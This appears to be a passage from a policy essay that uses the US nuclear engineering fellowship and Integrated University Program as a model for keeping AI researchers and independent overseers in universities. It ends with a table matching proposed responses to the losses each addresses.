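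The American government has rescued a shrinking field before. In the 1990s few students chose nuclear engineering, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Cornell and Michigan closed research reactors soon afterwards. The Department of Energy paid for fellowships, university research and the upkeep of campus reactors. By 2005 undergraduate enrolment had tripled since the late 1990s to more than 1,500, a level the department had not expected the field to reach until 2015. Bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering rose from fewer than 200 in 2003 to more than 400 in 2007, according to surveys by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education.

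The president's budget for 2007 proposed to end the programme on the grounds that it had met its target. But Congress continued to support the field, and in 2009 it set up the Integrated University Program, which offered $15 million a year to each of three agencies. One of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactors, used some of the money for scholarships, fellowships, and grants to new professors who didn't yet have tenure. Students who accepted a scholarship or fellowship had to work in the nuclear field for six months for every year of support.

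Nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the recovery in nuclear engineering enrolment can't be attributed entirely to the money. Energy prices were rising, and a 2005 law offered subsidies for new reactors, which gave students more reason to expect jobs. Enrolment also doesn't measure whether the graduates became good overseers. AI also has a different problem from nuclear engineering, which lacked students. AI has plenty of students but is at risk of losing the people who teach them.

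The grants for new professors are therefore a better model for AI than the help with enrolment. A regulator's share of $15 million a year would pay for 60 junior posts at $250,000 each, including research costs. The nuclear version let graduates meet the work requirement in industry, but an AI version would have to require work for a university, a public agency or an independent evaluator. Under the same terms, a five-year doctorate would require two and a half years of such work, and someone with an offer from Anthropic might prefer to repay the money.

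### Which response addresses which loss

None of these measures reliably gives universities access to unreleased models. That would take an agreement with a company or a new law.

| Response | Loss it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Matching offers | A particular supervisor | Not recorded in studies of departures |
| Fairer pay and credit for public work | Young researchers and advice to governments | Indirect, from jobs in industry |
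| Leave with conditions | Supervisors and what they learn at companies | Universities have not published return rates |
| Public computing power | The means to do research | Over 800 American projects, but no figures on who stayed |
| Open university models | Models that anyone can inspect | Apertus and Marin are in use, but are weaker than frontier models |
| A legal right to data | Access on terms the company doesn't set | Few or no approvals for non-public data by September 2026 |
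| Company-funded programmes | Research money and model access | Effect on findings about AI not measured |
| Examinations without AI, and replication | Students' judgement | Short trials on learning, none on overseers |
| Joint degrees | Experts who understand both law and AI | None yet |
| Reserved posts | Independent supervisors | Nuclear enrolment tripled, but for several reasons |
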